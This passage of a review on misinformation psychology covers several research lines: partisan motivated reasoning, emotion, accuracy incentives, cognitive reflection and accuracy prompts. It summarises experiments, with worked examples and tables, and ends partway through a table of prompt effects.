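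The identity-based model, which the psychologists Jay Van Bavel and Andrea Pereira proposed in 2018, also attributes partisan belief to motivation, but does not depend on good reasoners being more biased. In this model, people want accurate beliefs but also want to belong to a group and have status in it. Supporting a party can meet those social needs. When those needs matter more to someone than accuracy, that person is likely to accept a false claim that flatters the party or reject a true one that embarrasses it.

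The balance between the goals of accuracy and loyalty can shift. A voter might judge a rumour about a candidate differently when betting on the election than at a party rally. The model therefore predicts that rewarding accuracy will shrink the partisan gap and rewarding loyalty will widen it.

*Political Psychology in the Digital (mis)Information age* (Van Bavel, Harris and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of both believing and sharing news. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation* summarises the model's main risk factors for believing false news as including partisan bias and polarization, as well as a person's intellectual style and how familiar the claim is. Including such varied factors makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because few results would contradict it.

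### Anger, anxiety and party loyalty

Neither account covers passing emotions in much detail, but affective intelligence theory predicts that anger makes people rely more on party loyalty and anxiety makes them rely on it less. Weeks (2015) tested this prediction with false political claims in *Emotions, Partisanship, and Misperceptions*.

Weeks asked 768 American adults to write for at least two minutes. Some wrote about what made them angry about immigration reform or the death penalty, others about what made them anxious about one of these issues, and a control group about something relaxing. Everyone then read an invented news article containing four false claims about one of the two issues, attributed to either Republicans or Democrats in Congress. For some participants, the article also explained why the claims were wrong. Finally, participants rated how true each claim was.

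The experiment manipulated emotion before people saw the claims, then measured belief. Neither anger nor anxiety affected belief on average, but both changed how people responded to the party label when the article contained no correction. Angry people believed their own party's false claims more than the comparison group did, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = .03). Anxious people believed the opposing party's false claims more, by 0.42 points (p = .02). After a correction, neither emotion made a significant difference.

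Weeks's statistical model for anxiety assumed that angry participants responded to the party label in the same way as those who had written about relaxing, so both groups helped to set the baseline for judging the anxious participants. The model for anger had the same problem, because anxious participants helped to set its baseline.

The published coefficients and group sizes allow a rough estimate for each group. Angry participants believed uncorrected claims from their own party about 0.5 points more than claims from the other party. For relaxed participants the difference was about 0.1 points, and anxious participants believed their own party's claims about 0.3 points less than the other party's. The order still fits affective intelligence theory. But the evidence that anger and anxiety differ from each other is stronger than the evidence that either differs from calm.

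The writing task also raised anxiety only slightly. It averaged 1.95 out of 5 in the anxious group and 1.71 in the control group. Because every claim was false, the study cannot show whether anxious people became worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more open to the other party's claims.

Martel and colleagues did not find this pattern in their study of mood. Feeling hostile and feeling nervous had similar links with belief in concordant and discordant headlines. Two differences between the studies might explain this. Weeks made people angry or anxious about a political issue and then showed them claims about it, whereas Martel and colleagues measured moods that could have had any cause. Weeks also varied who made a claim, while Martel and colleagues varied which side it favoured. The two can differ, since a false claim that immigrants commit more crime favours the political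 right even if a Democrat makes it.

Anger may affect partisan thinking even when it is unrelated to the issue. In *Seeing Red*, Huber, Van Boven and colleagues (2015) found that anger from unrelated sources strengthened the link between identifying as a Republican and holding partisan attitudes. They studied attitudes, not beliefs about whether news was true. In *Angry and Wrong*, Weeks (2024) uses a survey that questioned Americans three times during the 2020 election to argue that political anger helps explain why people who use partisan media hold more false beliefs. The survey followed people in ordinary life, which the experiment could not do, but it did not assign anger at random.

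### Partisan gaps without motivation

Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want to be true. Their existing beliefs could lead them to judge the same headline differently even if everyone cared only about the truth. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that common study designs often cannot establish that motivation is the cause of such differences. Researchers can choose at random which headlines people see, but they cannot assign people to parties.

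Suppose a website reports that a new gun law has cut crime. Two readers have never heard of the website. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that it always reports the truth and a 50% chance that it picks its conclusions at random. If the law did cut crime, the website had a 75% chance of saying so, and if the law did not, a 25% chance. Let p be the probability that a reader gave to the law's success beforehand. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, the probability after reading the report is:

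0.75p / [0.75p + 0.25(1 − p)]

| | Reader who expected the law to work | Reader who doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before reading (p) | 80% | 20% |
| Belief after reading | 92% | 43% |
| Trust in the website before reading | 50% | 50% |
| Trust in the website after reading | 62% | 29% |

Both readers become more confident that the law worked, as they should. But they still disagree by 49 points, and the doubter now trusts the website less. A researcher who saw only the final ratings might accuse one or both of wishful thinking, although neither cared whether the law worked.

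*Reasoning about climate change* argues that when evidence contradicts much of what a person knows, it can be rational to conclude that the source is unreliable. Knowing a source's party can also help people judge its claims. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* reports that political sources are more persuasive when their claims go against their own leaning. People have good reason to listen to a Republican senator who admits that a Republican policy failed, since the senator had an incentive to deny it.

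When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what people believed beforehand, the advantage for people whose politics matched the right answer fell only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points. This is some evidence of motivated reasoning, especially since the task was to say what a table showed, which a person can do correctly while doubting its conclusion. It isn't conclusive, because a brief question about prior beliefs may miss much of what people think they know, and a surprising result might make people recheck the numbers whether or not they dislike it.

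Accounting for prior beliefs can also hide the role of motivation. If someone has spent ten years dismissing inconvenient reports, those dismissals will have shaped their beliefs. Judging the next report in light of those beliefs may be rational, but the beliefs are partly a product of motivated reasoning.

### Paying people to be accurate

Researchers can also test for motivation by paying partisans for correct answers. This should bring the two sides' answers closer together if partisans sometimes put loyalty before accuracy, but make little difference if they disagree only because they have different prior beliefs.

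In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, published in 2023, researchers tested whether paying people for accuracy changes which political news they believe. Participants judged 16 true and false headlines, and some could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. Payment shrank the partisan gap in belief by about 30% and made participants better at telling true headlines from false ones. This improvement came mainly from greater belief in true headlines that favored the other party. In the first experiment, paid participants rated 52% of these headlines as true, compared with 38% for unpaid participants. Payment hardly changed belief in false headlines.

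The result is good evidence against the claim that prior beliefs explain the whole gap, but weaker evidence that partisans had been defending their side. Paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline, so payment may have worked by making them think harder, which would also fit the reflective reasoning account. They also knew that fact-checkers' verdicts decided the bonus, and some may have answered by guessing what a fact-checker would say.

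The fourth experiment partly addressed the worry about guessing. One group received no money but read that most people value accuracy and expected feedback on how well they had done. This raised belief in true discordant headlines from 35% to 44% but did not significantly reduce the overall partisan gap.

The second experiment tested the social side of the identity-based model by paying some participants to predict which headlines their own party would like. This made them slightly more willing to share news that fit their politics, whether true or false, but did not significantly widen the partisan gap in belief. Party loyalty may therefore be easier to bring out in what people share than in what they believe.

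Payment for accuracy may also work less well on new claims, because participants don't already know which ones are false and so can't simply drop them. For *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) therefore wrote 20 short statements about obscure findings from academic journals and altered half to contradict the evidence. In three studies, 1,344 liberal and conservative Americans judged whether the statements were true.

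In the first study, participants gained or lost 10 cents for each answer, which reduced the partisan gap by about a third. The second study raised the stakes to $1.50 and used a different survey platform, and the gap fell by only about a fifth. Participants' remaining bias cost them an average of $7.20 each. In the third study, calling a statement false neither earned nor lost them money. Most of the gap remained even when participants lost three times as much for wrongly accepting a statement as they earned for correctly accepting one.

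Stein and colleagues conclude that most of the partisans sincerely believed their answers. This counts against the idea that people mainly pretend to believe news that helps their side. It does not show why the partisans held these beliefs, because both prior knowledge and wishful thinking can produce sincere beliefs. Motivated reasoning would be hard to remove with financial incentives if people did not realise they were doing it.

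### Hostility and sharing

People can share news that helps their party without believing it, so partisan feeling might affect what people share more than what they believe. The feeling political scientists study most in this context is affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing one. It is a lasting attitude towards groups, unlike a mood or a reaction to a headline.

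In *Partisan polarization is the primary psychological motivation behind political fake news sharing on Twitter* (2021), Osmundsen and colleagues found that people with more negative views of the opposing party were more likely to share false news. They concluded that partisans share news that suits their side mainly out of hostility to the other side, and care more about its political usefulness than its quality.

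The evidence was a correlation. People who follow politics closely may both dislike the other party more and share more political news of every kind, including some that is false. Years of sharing hostile stories might also make people more hostile.

Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, tested for cause and effect by changing how people felt about their opponents. The same team's earlier manuscript, Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024), describes the experiment in detail. The 785 participants were American partisans who used Facebook or Twitter and said they shared political news. They played two rounds of a money game with a partner who supposedly belonged to the opposing party but was actually a scripted computer program. In each round, the partner gave them either $8 or nothing and said that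 the participant's party was a reason.

Participants then saw true and false headlines from around the 2020 election and its aftermath, and rated how likely they were to share each one from 1 to 6. Those who had met the generous partner were 0.12 points more willing to share false headlines and 0.11 points more willing to share true ones than those who had met the mean partner, but neither difference was statistically significant. Sharing discernment was almost identical in the two groups. Both groups were about a point more willing to share concordant headlines than discordant ones, though this gap was slightly smaller for false headlines among those who had met the generous partner.

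That exception arose because people who had met the generous partner were 0.22 points more willing to share false headlines that favoured the other party, but no less willing to share those that favoured their own. Kinder feelings towards opponents might therefore make people more even-handed without making them more careful about the truth. But this finding was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, so it may be due to chance.

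### What the null result rules out

The experiment tested a narrow question, and its estimates are fairly precise. The 95% confidence interval for the generous partner's effect on sharing false headlines runs from −0.05 to 0.28, so a reduction of more than 0.05 points is unlikely. For sharing discernment, the standard error implies an interval from about −0.14 to 0.12. This just excludes the 0.14-point improvement that an accuracy prompt produced in the same experiment.

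However, the game barely changed how people felt. It reduced affective polarization by 4.7 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, whereas three rounds of the same game reduced it by 14.3 points in an earlier study by Broockman, Kalla and Westwood. A full standard deviation is more than six times the reduction the game achieved. If the effects on sharing grew in proportion, the data would be consistent with a reduction of that size lowering the sharing of false headlines by at most about 0.3 points and improving sharing discernment by at most about 0.8. The actual estimate for false headlines was in the opposite direction, but given these limits, the experiment cannot rule out a substantial effect of strong hostility.

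Meeting a friendly stranger in a game is also unlikely to undo the effects of years of political conflict. People may feel slightly warmer toward ordinary supporters of the other party for a few minutes and still want to damage that party. The experiment is therefore good evidence that improving people's feelings toward opponents slightly and briefly does little to reduce the sharing of false news, but it is much weaker evidence for the general claim in the paper's title.

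Experiments on belief leave similar doubts. Jenke (2024) used the same game and concluded that reducing affective polarization reduces belief in misinformation. But according to Calianos and colleagues, the game itself had no significant effect on belief in Jenke's data. Jenke's conclusion came from a statistical model that assumes nothing else affects both polarization and belief, an unlikely assumption.

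The United States may also be an unusual place to test this. In the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous*, which discusses a survey experiment in nine democracies, the researcher Berntzen suggests that American polarization may have become too high for experiments to reduce. If so, null results from the United States would show that polarization is hard to change there, not that it is harmless. Broockman and colleagues did reduce it among Americans and found no effect on a range of other political outcomes, but they did not test whether people shared less false news.

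## Reflective reasoning and the failure to think

The reflective reasoning account can explain belief in false news without appealing to party loyalty. On this view, a Democrat who believes an invented story about a Republican senator probably just did not stop to think, and a moment's reflection might have raised doubts.

### Dual-process theory and the bat-and-ball problem

The account comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. Intuition, or System 1, is quick and automatic. Deliberation, or System 2, is slow and takes effort, but it can check and replace an intuitive answer. People tend to avoid this effort, so they leave many intuitive answers unchecked.

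Psychologists measure how readily people check their intuitions with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick introduced in 2005. Its best-known problem concerns a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10. The bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so:

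x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but in one study 65% of people gave the intuitive answer of 10 cents. The arithmetic is easy, so psychologists usually take this mistake as a sign that someone did not check the answer.

### Reflection and concordant falsehoods

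If Kahan is right, people with high CRT scores should be especially good at finding grounds to believe false headlines that suit their politics. For example, a Trump supporter with a high score should be more likely than one with a low score to believe a false report that Hillary Clinton was drunk on election night. The reflective account predicts that the high scorer will be less likely to believe it, because thinking about the story should reveal how unlikely it is.

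In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) tested these predictions in two Mechanical Turk studies, with 802 and 2,644 participants. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 or 30 headlines, half of them false, and answered seven CRT questions, four of which needed no arithmetic. The researchers classed participants as Clinton or Trump supporters based on which candidate they would choose if they had to. The table shows how CRT scores correlated with belief in false political headlines and with truth discernment.

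| | Belief in false headlines, Study 1 | Belief in false headlines, Study 2 | Discernment, Study 1 | Discernment, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, concordant | −.25 | −.20 | .28 | .23 |
| Clinton supporters, discordant | −.16 | −.21 | .10 | .19 |
| Trump supporters, concordant | −.08 | −.14 | .20 | .15 |
| Trump supporters, discordant | −.12 | −.17 | .23 | .15 |

All of these correlations except the −.08 were statistically significant. More reflective people never believed false headlines that matched their politics more than less reflective people did, which is strong evidence against Kahan's prediction for this kind of headline.

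The relationship is modest, though. Across all headlines, CRT scores correlated with discernment at .27 in the first study and .22 in the second. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .22 means about 57% of people with above-average CRT scores would also have above-average discernment, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Sharing followed a different pattern. Reflective people were less willing to share headlines, whether false or true, and CRT scores had little or no correlation with sharing discernment (between −.02 and .12). Participants had just rated each headline's accuracy, which may have made the less reflective ones more careful than usual about sharing.

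For each of 44 political headlines, Pennycook and Rand also compared the correlation between CRT scores and belief with how plausible people in a pretest had found the headline. Reflective people were less inclined than others to believe implausible headlines and more inclined to believe plausible ones. Across headlines, the two measures were strongly correlated, at .80 for Clinton supporters and .82 for Trump supporters. Which party a headline favoured had no significant effect.

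Reflection therefore seems to help people notice when a story is implausible. This works well against stories invented to attract attention, which are often outlandish. It should help less with false stories that sound reasonable, and it could lead people to reject true stories that sound absurd.

### Judging headlines in a hurry

Reflective people may differ from others in many ways, so these correlations cannot show that reflection itself improves judgement. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, varied how much people could deliberate. Their main experiment had 1,012 participants, about 600 of whom judged each of 16 political headlines twice. The first time, they had seven seconds to say whether the headline accurately described a real event, while remembering a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. They then saw the headline again and answered with no time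 limit and nothing to remember. The rest judged each headline once, at their own pace.

When people had time to think, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The odds of believing a false headline appear to have fallen by about a third, based on the published coefficients. If 30% of people believed a false headline at first, about 23% would still believe it after thinking. Deliberation also helped people tell true headlines from false ones in an earlier test with 623 people and non-political headlines.

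People believed headlines that fit their politics more than headlines that didn't, but this gap was the same in their first and final answers. If people had used the extra time before their final answer to find excuses for believing their own side, the gap should have grown.

Hurried participants believed more false headlines than participants who were not hurried, whichever side the headlines favoured. They also believed fewer true headlines that favoured their opponents, but about as many that favoured their own side. Haste may therefore make people more likely to dismiss accurate news that helps their opponents. However, this analysis was unplanned, and the change between first and final answers did not show the same pattern.

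The seven-second limit was the average time people in a pretest took to read a headline. Slower readers may have had to answer before they finished reading, so some of the harm may have come from missing part of the headline.

Memory load on its own may have little effect on whether people believe false headlines. Puebla and colleagues asked 634 people in Chile, nearly all of them university students, to judge COVID-19 headlines while remembering a five-digit number. They accepted 9.2% of false headlines with the number in mind and 8.4% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the headlines were easy for this group to judge. There was also no time limit, and participants took longer to answer when they had a number to remember, which may have made up for the distraction.

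Researchers have also begun to study the effects of haste in everyday life. In a conceptual replication of the experiment by Bago and colleagues, described in *Samply Stream API*, a 2025 paper on research methods, people judged current news on their smartphones throughout the day. In the related study *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026), some headlines disappeared after seven seconds and others stayed on the screen. Either way, participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so the limit may have tested their memory of the headline as well as how much they thought about it.

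### Whether more thought would help

Experiments that force people to hurry show that too little thought does harm, but not that people who can already think for as long as they like would benefit from thinking more. Similarly, losing a night's sleep makes people drive worse, but a well-rested driver wouldn't necessarily improve by sleeping longer.

The experiment by Bago and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that more thought helps people tell true headlines from false ones. People who judged every headline twice were no better at this than those who judged it once at their own pace. They were slightly worse on headlines that went against their politics, perhaps because they stuck to their first answers. Martel and colleagues likewise found that telling people to rely on reason did not improve their discernment.

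Participants who have time and know the question is about accuracy may already be thinking as much as is useful. People scrolling through a feed may be more like the hurried participants, and if so, they would gain more from further thought. That comparison is a guess, because none of these experiments tested people while they scrolled.

### What the Cognitive Reflection Test measures

A high CRT score may reflect skill with numbers as well as a habit of checking one's first answer. *Lazy, not biased* included some questions without arithmetic to reduce this problem, but Pennycook and Rand accept that skill with numbers contributes to the scores and that their studies cannot separate willingness to think from ability.

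High scorers may also know more about politics. One false headline in the first study claimed that a federal court in Pennsylvania had granted the legal authority to remove Trump. A reader who knows how a president can lose office can reject that without much thought. CRT scores still correlated with discernment, at .24, when the researchers left out headlines that participants had seen before. Recognition of particular stories therefore can't fully explain the correlation, but general knowledge of politics may.

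Reflective people are better at telling true news from false even when they have to hurry, so deliberation probably doesn't explain all of their advantage. Bago and colleagues found that people with high CRT scores already did better in their first, hurried answers, though their advantage grew when they had time to think. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, the link between CRT scores and this ability was about as strong under time pressure as without it. High scorers probably have better intuitions about news, or more knowledge to base them on, as well as a greater willingness to check.

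Formal education does not seem to explain the link. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, the meta-analysis of 31 American studies, Sultan, Tump and colleagues found no clear relationship between education and the ability to tell true news from false. More educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true. The researchers say it is unclear what the CRT measures. High scorers may put in more effort, resist their biases better, or make better use of clues such as a headline's source.

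People gain both knowledge and reasoning skill as they grow up, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection* (2025) found that discernment improved steadily from age 11 to adulthood. Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test was related to discernment among both adolescents and adults.

### Partisan bias in reflective people

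The title *Lazy, not biased* suggests that laziness and bias are competing explanations. Pennycook and Rand note that participants were better at telling true from false when headlines matched their politics, and take this as evidence against motivated reasoning. Batailler and colleagues object that partisan bias mainly affects how readily people call a headline true (response bias). Someone can be good at telling true headlines from false ones and still require less evidence to believe those that favor their own side.

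The table shows how this could work for two invented groups of partisans. Each figure is the percentage of headlines that the group believes.

| | Less reflective | More reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant true headlines | 76% | 84% |
| Concordant false headlines | 38% | 27% |
| Discordant true headlines | 62% | 73% |
| Discordant false headlines | 24% | 16% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| c for concordant headlines | −0.2 | −0.2 |
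| c for discordant headlines | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The more reflective group believes less of the false news that favors its own side, as the reflective account predicts. But it still has a lower threshold for believing news that favors its side than for other news, and the difference is as large as in the less reflective group.

Batailler and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they reanalysed the data from *Lazy, not biased*. People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones. People at every CRT score more readily accepted headlines that suited their politics, and the size of this bias did not vary with the score. Reflective people were also somewhat readier to call any headline false, although this result was significant only in the second study and in the two studies combined. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia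 statements?* (2026) found similar caution outside the news, with reflective people giving lower truth ratings to both conspiracy and trivia statements.

The meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues supports most of this. Of the characteristics in its main model, analytical thinking had the strongest link with discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Political match between headline and reader had no clear link with discrimination but a strong one with response bias. People were more likely to call a headline true if it matched their politics, whether or not it was true.

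The meta-analysis differs from the reanalysis in finding that partisan bias was slightly stronger among people who scored higher on analytical thinking, as Kahan would expect. Sultan and colleagues advise treating this result carefully because the effect was small and because large studies of motivated numeracy had found nothing similar. Even if the effect is real, it probably does not make reflective people more likely to believe falsehoods that suit their politics, because the model's other estimates suggest that their better ability to tell true news from false and their greater caution would outweigh the extra bias.

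Familiarity had an even stronger link with response bias. In the six studies that asked participants whether they had seen a headline before, participants were much more willing to believe familiar headlines, true or false. Familiarity had no clear link with discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Some headlines may have felt familiar because they seemed true.

Sultan and colleagues add that people probably see more news that suits their politics, so some apparent partisan bias may come from familiarity. A Republican might believe a story about a corrupt Democrat because they have already seen several like it in their feed.

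### Evidence from outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American, but studies elsewhere have also linked reflection to better discernment. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested 274 Americans on political headlines, then 222 people, most of them British, on claims about COVID-19 vaccines. In both studies, people with higher CRT scores tended to be better at telling true from false, with a correlation of .30 in the American study. Reflection had no reliable link with partisan bias or with a general readiness to believe.

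In the Chilean study, CRT scores correlated with discrimination at .18. Puebla and colleagues note that the correlation may have been low because students who rejected over 90% of false headlines had little room to differ from one another.

Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,025 Italians. They measured need for cognition (how much people enjoy thinking) instead of using the CRT. People who enjoyed thinking less were worse at recognising real and fake news, as were people with right-wing, populist or conspiracist views, which suggests that habits of thought and political outlook both matter. However, *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* (2026) cites research in which the link between need for cognition and susceptibility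 became weak or inconsistent once researchers accounted for general cognitive ability.

These studies make it unlikely that the link between reflection and discernment is specific to American politics. But their evidence for the link is correlational, and only the Chilean study also tried to limit how much people could think.

### Emotion and reflection are not opposites

Neither Pennycook and Rand nor Bago and colleagues measured or changed what participants felt, so their results do not show that emotion belongs to System 1 or that every emotional reader has failed to think. The bat-and-ball problem shows that people can make quick mistakes without emotion, since a question about the price of a ball is unlikely to provoke strong feelings.

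Careful thinking can also include paying attention to a feeling and its cause. A reader alarmed by a report of poisoned tap water might ask whether the alarm comes from the report or from a bad day at work. In Schwarz and Clore's first experiment, sad participants rated their lives as less satisfying unless they could blame the room for their mood.

Emotion may also result from reflection. Many of the Austrians in the study by Lühring and colleagues seem to have been angry at false news because they had recognised it as false. A researcher who recorded only their anger might wrongly conclude that they were too emotional to think.

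How upset people are is a poor guide to how much they are thinking, because some emotions may even prompt reflection. The processing-style theory predicts that sad people examine claims more closely, and affective intelligence theory predicts that anxious people look for new information. An angry partisan may also think hard, but only about what could be wrong with the other side's story.

Neuroticism, a personality trait that involves frequent negative emotions, doesn't seem to matter much either. In their American study, Hubeny and colleagues expected people high in neuroticism to defend their political beliefs more strongly, but the trait had no correlation with partisan bias and almost none with discrimination (−.02). The study measured personality, so we can infer little from it about the effect of being upset while reading.

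To test whether emotion harms judgement by preventing reflection, researchers could make some participants angry, then have half of the angry participants and half of the others judge headlines under the time limit and memory load that Bago and colleagues used. If anger harms judgement by preventing deliberation, it should have less effect on people who already have no chance to deliberate. If it harms the judgement of hurried and unhurried people equally, it must work in some other way, perhaps because people treat their anger as evidence.

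### How both accounts could be right

The reflective account conflicts with the claim that good thinkers are more biased, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that party loyalty affects what people believe. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, a review by Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), treats poor discrimination between true and false information, a general readiness to believe, and partisan bias as separate reasons for accepting falsehoods. Hubeny and colleagues found that each independently predicted belief in false headlines. Making a careless partisan think more carefully may therefore not reduce the effect of party loyalty on what they believe.

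The two accounts may also overlap in how people judge plausibility. Pennycook and Rand suggest that partisans disagree about headlines partly because they start with different beliefs. If reflective readers judge a headline by its plausibility, they will rely on those beliefs, which years of party loyalty may have shaped. A careful Democrat and a careful Republican could both reject an absurd story about a drunken candidate, yet disagree about a believable report that a governor took bribes.

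Pennycook and Rand accept that asking participants about accuracy may have made them more objective, and that reminding people of their political identity might increase motivated reasoning. They also suggest that reflection helps less on subjects such as climate science, where most people lack the training to work out the answer for themselves. Even careful readers' beliefs may then depend more on party loyalty, or on trust in the experts their party favours.

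## Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt is a short message or question that makes people think about accuracy before they decide what to share. Psychologists developed these prompts because people often say they would share headlines that few of them would rate as true if asked.

### The gap between belief and sharing

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues measured this gap among about 1,000 Americans who said they would consider sharing political content. Everyone saw the same 36 political headlines, half of them false. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge whether each headline was accurate and the rest to say whether they would consider sharing it.

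| | Effect on "accurate" answers | Effect on "would share" answers |
|---|---|---|
| True instead of false | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Concordant instead of discordant | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

Whether a headline was true affected participants' accuracy judgments far more than whether it matched their politics, but political match had more effect on what they would consider sharing. Participants rated 18.2% of the false headlines that matched their politics as accurate but would have shared 37.4% of them. One false headline claimed that more than 500 members of a migrant caravan had been arrested with suicide vests. Among Republicans, 15.7% rated it accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

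Researchers randomly assigned participants either to judge whether headlines were accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing them, so no participant answered both questions. If the two groups were alike, at least 35% of Republicans would have considered sharing the caravan story without being willing to call it accurate.

People who share false content may be confused about what is true, care more about other things than truth, or care about truth but not think about it while scrolling. Confusion cannot explain all of this sharing, since people are much better at telling true content from false when asked about accuracy. Pennycook and colleagues doubt that people care more about other things, because most say they value accuracy. In a separate survey of 401 Americans, participants rated accuracy as more important to their sharing than whether content was surprising, interesting,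 funny or politically agreeable. That is weak evidence by itself, because few people would admit that they don't care whether what they share is true.

### The limited-attention model

The supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* expresses the third explanation as a formula. The formula gives each headline a utility, U, which measures how much a person expects to gain from sharing it. In the version the researchers fitted to their data, a headline has three features, each ranging from 0 to 1: how false it seems (F), how well it suits the person's politics (P) and how funny it is (H).

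U = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂P + a₃β₃H

The β terms are preferences, meaning how much the person cares about each feature. The a terms represent attention. Each is 1 if the person considers that feature and 0 if not, and the model assumes that people can consider only two of the three at once. The chance of sharing rises with U along an S-shaped curve:

P(share) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ(U + k)))

Here θ sets how steep the curve is, and k shifts it left or right. In the simplest case, a person shares whenever U is above zero.

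The table shows how much utility two invented readers get from sharing a headline that is plainly false, perfectly agreeable politically and very funny (F, P and H are all 1). Both readers have a β of 1 for accuracy. The first has a β of 0.8 for politics and 0.5 for humour, while the second has 1.5 for politics and 1.2 for humour.

| Features considered | Reader who cares most about accuracy | Reader who cares least about accuracy |
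|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and politics | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy and humour | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Politics and humour | 1.3 | 2.7 |

A reminder about accuracy would help a reader who shares a false headline only when accuracy doesn't come to mind, but it would have no effect on one who would share it regardless. An experiment with prompts can therefore help to show which kind of reader is more common.

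The researchers fitted the model to two of their experiments and estimated that people without a prompt considered accuracy 40% of the time in one and 60% in the other, and that prompts raised both figures. People seemed to care about accuracy at least as much as about politics, and much more than about humour.

These estimates depend on the assumption that a prompt changes attention but not preferences. If rating a headline made people care more about accuracy, or want to look as if they did, the estimated effect of attention would include that change too. Participants who had seen a prompt did not later rate accurate sharing as more important than other participants did, which supports the assumption. The model also fits the data better than one in which people always consider every feature but give some less weight, although the difference was small in one of the two experiments (a mean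 squared error of 0.0036 against 0.0039).

### Inattention, confusion and deliberate sharing

In another experiment, Pennycook and colleagues tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. A control group said whether they would share each headline. A second group rated each headline's accuracy immediately before answering the same question, so they could not overlook accuracy. The main analysis covered 398 people who said they would consider sharing political content.

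Let S₀ be the proportion of false headlines that the control group would share, and S₁ the proportion for the group that rated accuracy first. Let q be the fraction of the false headlines shared by the second group that they had rated accurate. Then:

Inattention = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀

Confusion = q × S₁/S₀

Deliberate sharing = (1 − q) × S₁/S₀

Inattention accounted for an estimated 51.2% of the false headlines that people would normally share, confusion for 33.1% and deliberate sharing for 15.8%. So out of every 100 such headlines, people would drop about 51 after rating their accuracy. They would still share about 33 that they believed and 16 that they did not.

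"Inattention" here covers any reason why rating a headline's accuracy first makes people less willing to share it. Someone who has just told a researcher that a story is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, even if they knew all along that it was false. That would overstate inattention and understate deliberate sharing. The researchers also devised this analysis after the experiment, and the difference between inattention and confusion was not statistically significant (p = .098). The result is better evidence that asking about accuracy can greatly reduce stated sharing than that half of all false sharing comes from inattention.

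### How a prompt works

Asking people to rate every post would be impractical on a real platform, so most prompts appear once, before people see anything they might share. In the most common version:

1. The researchers ask participants to rate the accuracy of one headline that has nothing to do with politics, supposedly to help prepare another study.
2. Participants move on to a series of true and false headlines, with accuracy still on their minds.
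3. For each headline, they are more likely than usual to consider whether it is true.
4. If a headline seems false to them, they become less willing to share it.

An accuracy prompt gives people no information about the headlines they see next, so it can only help them use knowledge they already have. It should do little against a falsehood they find convincing.

Pennycook and colleagues tested this version in two experiments with 1,507 people who shared political content. On a scale from 0 to 100, willingness to share false headlines fell by 5.6 points, while willingness to share true ones hardly changed. The fall was 3.7 points when the researchers included people who said they never shared political content. In a third experiment, some participants rated how funny the first headline was instead of how accurate. This had no effect on sharing, so answering just any question about a headline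 is not enough to reduce the sharing of false ones.

The prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people found least plausible. The correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the effect of the prompt ranged from .61 to .71 across the three experiments. This supports step 4, because a prompt that only made people reluctant to share would also have reduced sharing of plausible headlines.

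Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, of misinformation, list six kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | What participants see or do |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Rate the accuracy of one or more neutral headlines |
| Importance | Say how important it is to them to share only accurate news |
| Norms | Read that most other people think sharing accurate news is very important |
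| Video | Watch a 30-second reminder to think about accuracy |
| Reason | Say how important it is to share only news they have thought about in a reasoned way, not an emotional one |
| Tips | Read brief advice on spotting false news |

Some accuracy prompts do more than direct attention. Tips can teach people something, and a message about norms may create social pressure. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024) used an openly persuasive prompt, which told participants that spreading misinformation is widely considered wrong and asked them to consider the accuracy of a false headline about a baby named after an emoji. If a prompt like this reduces sharing, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from attention.

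### What a 10% reduction means

Pennycook and Rand combined all 20 eligible experiments that their group ran in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants in total. Prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group. The table shows average willingness to share on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No prompt | Prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
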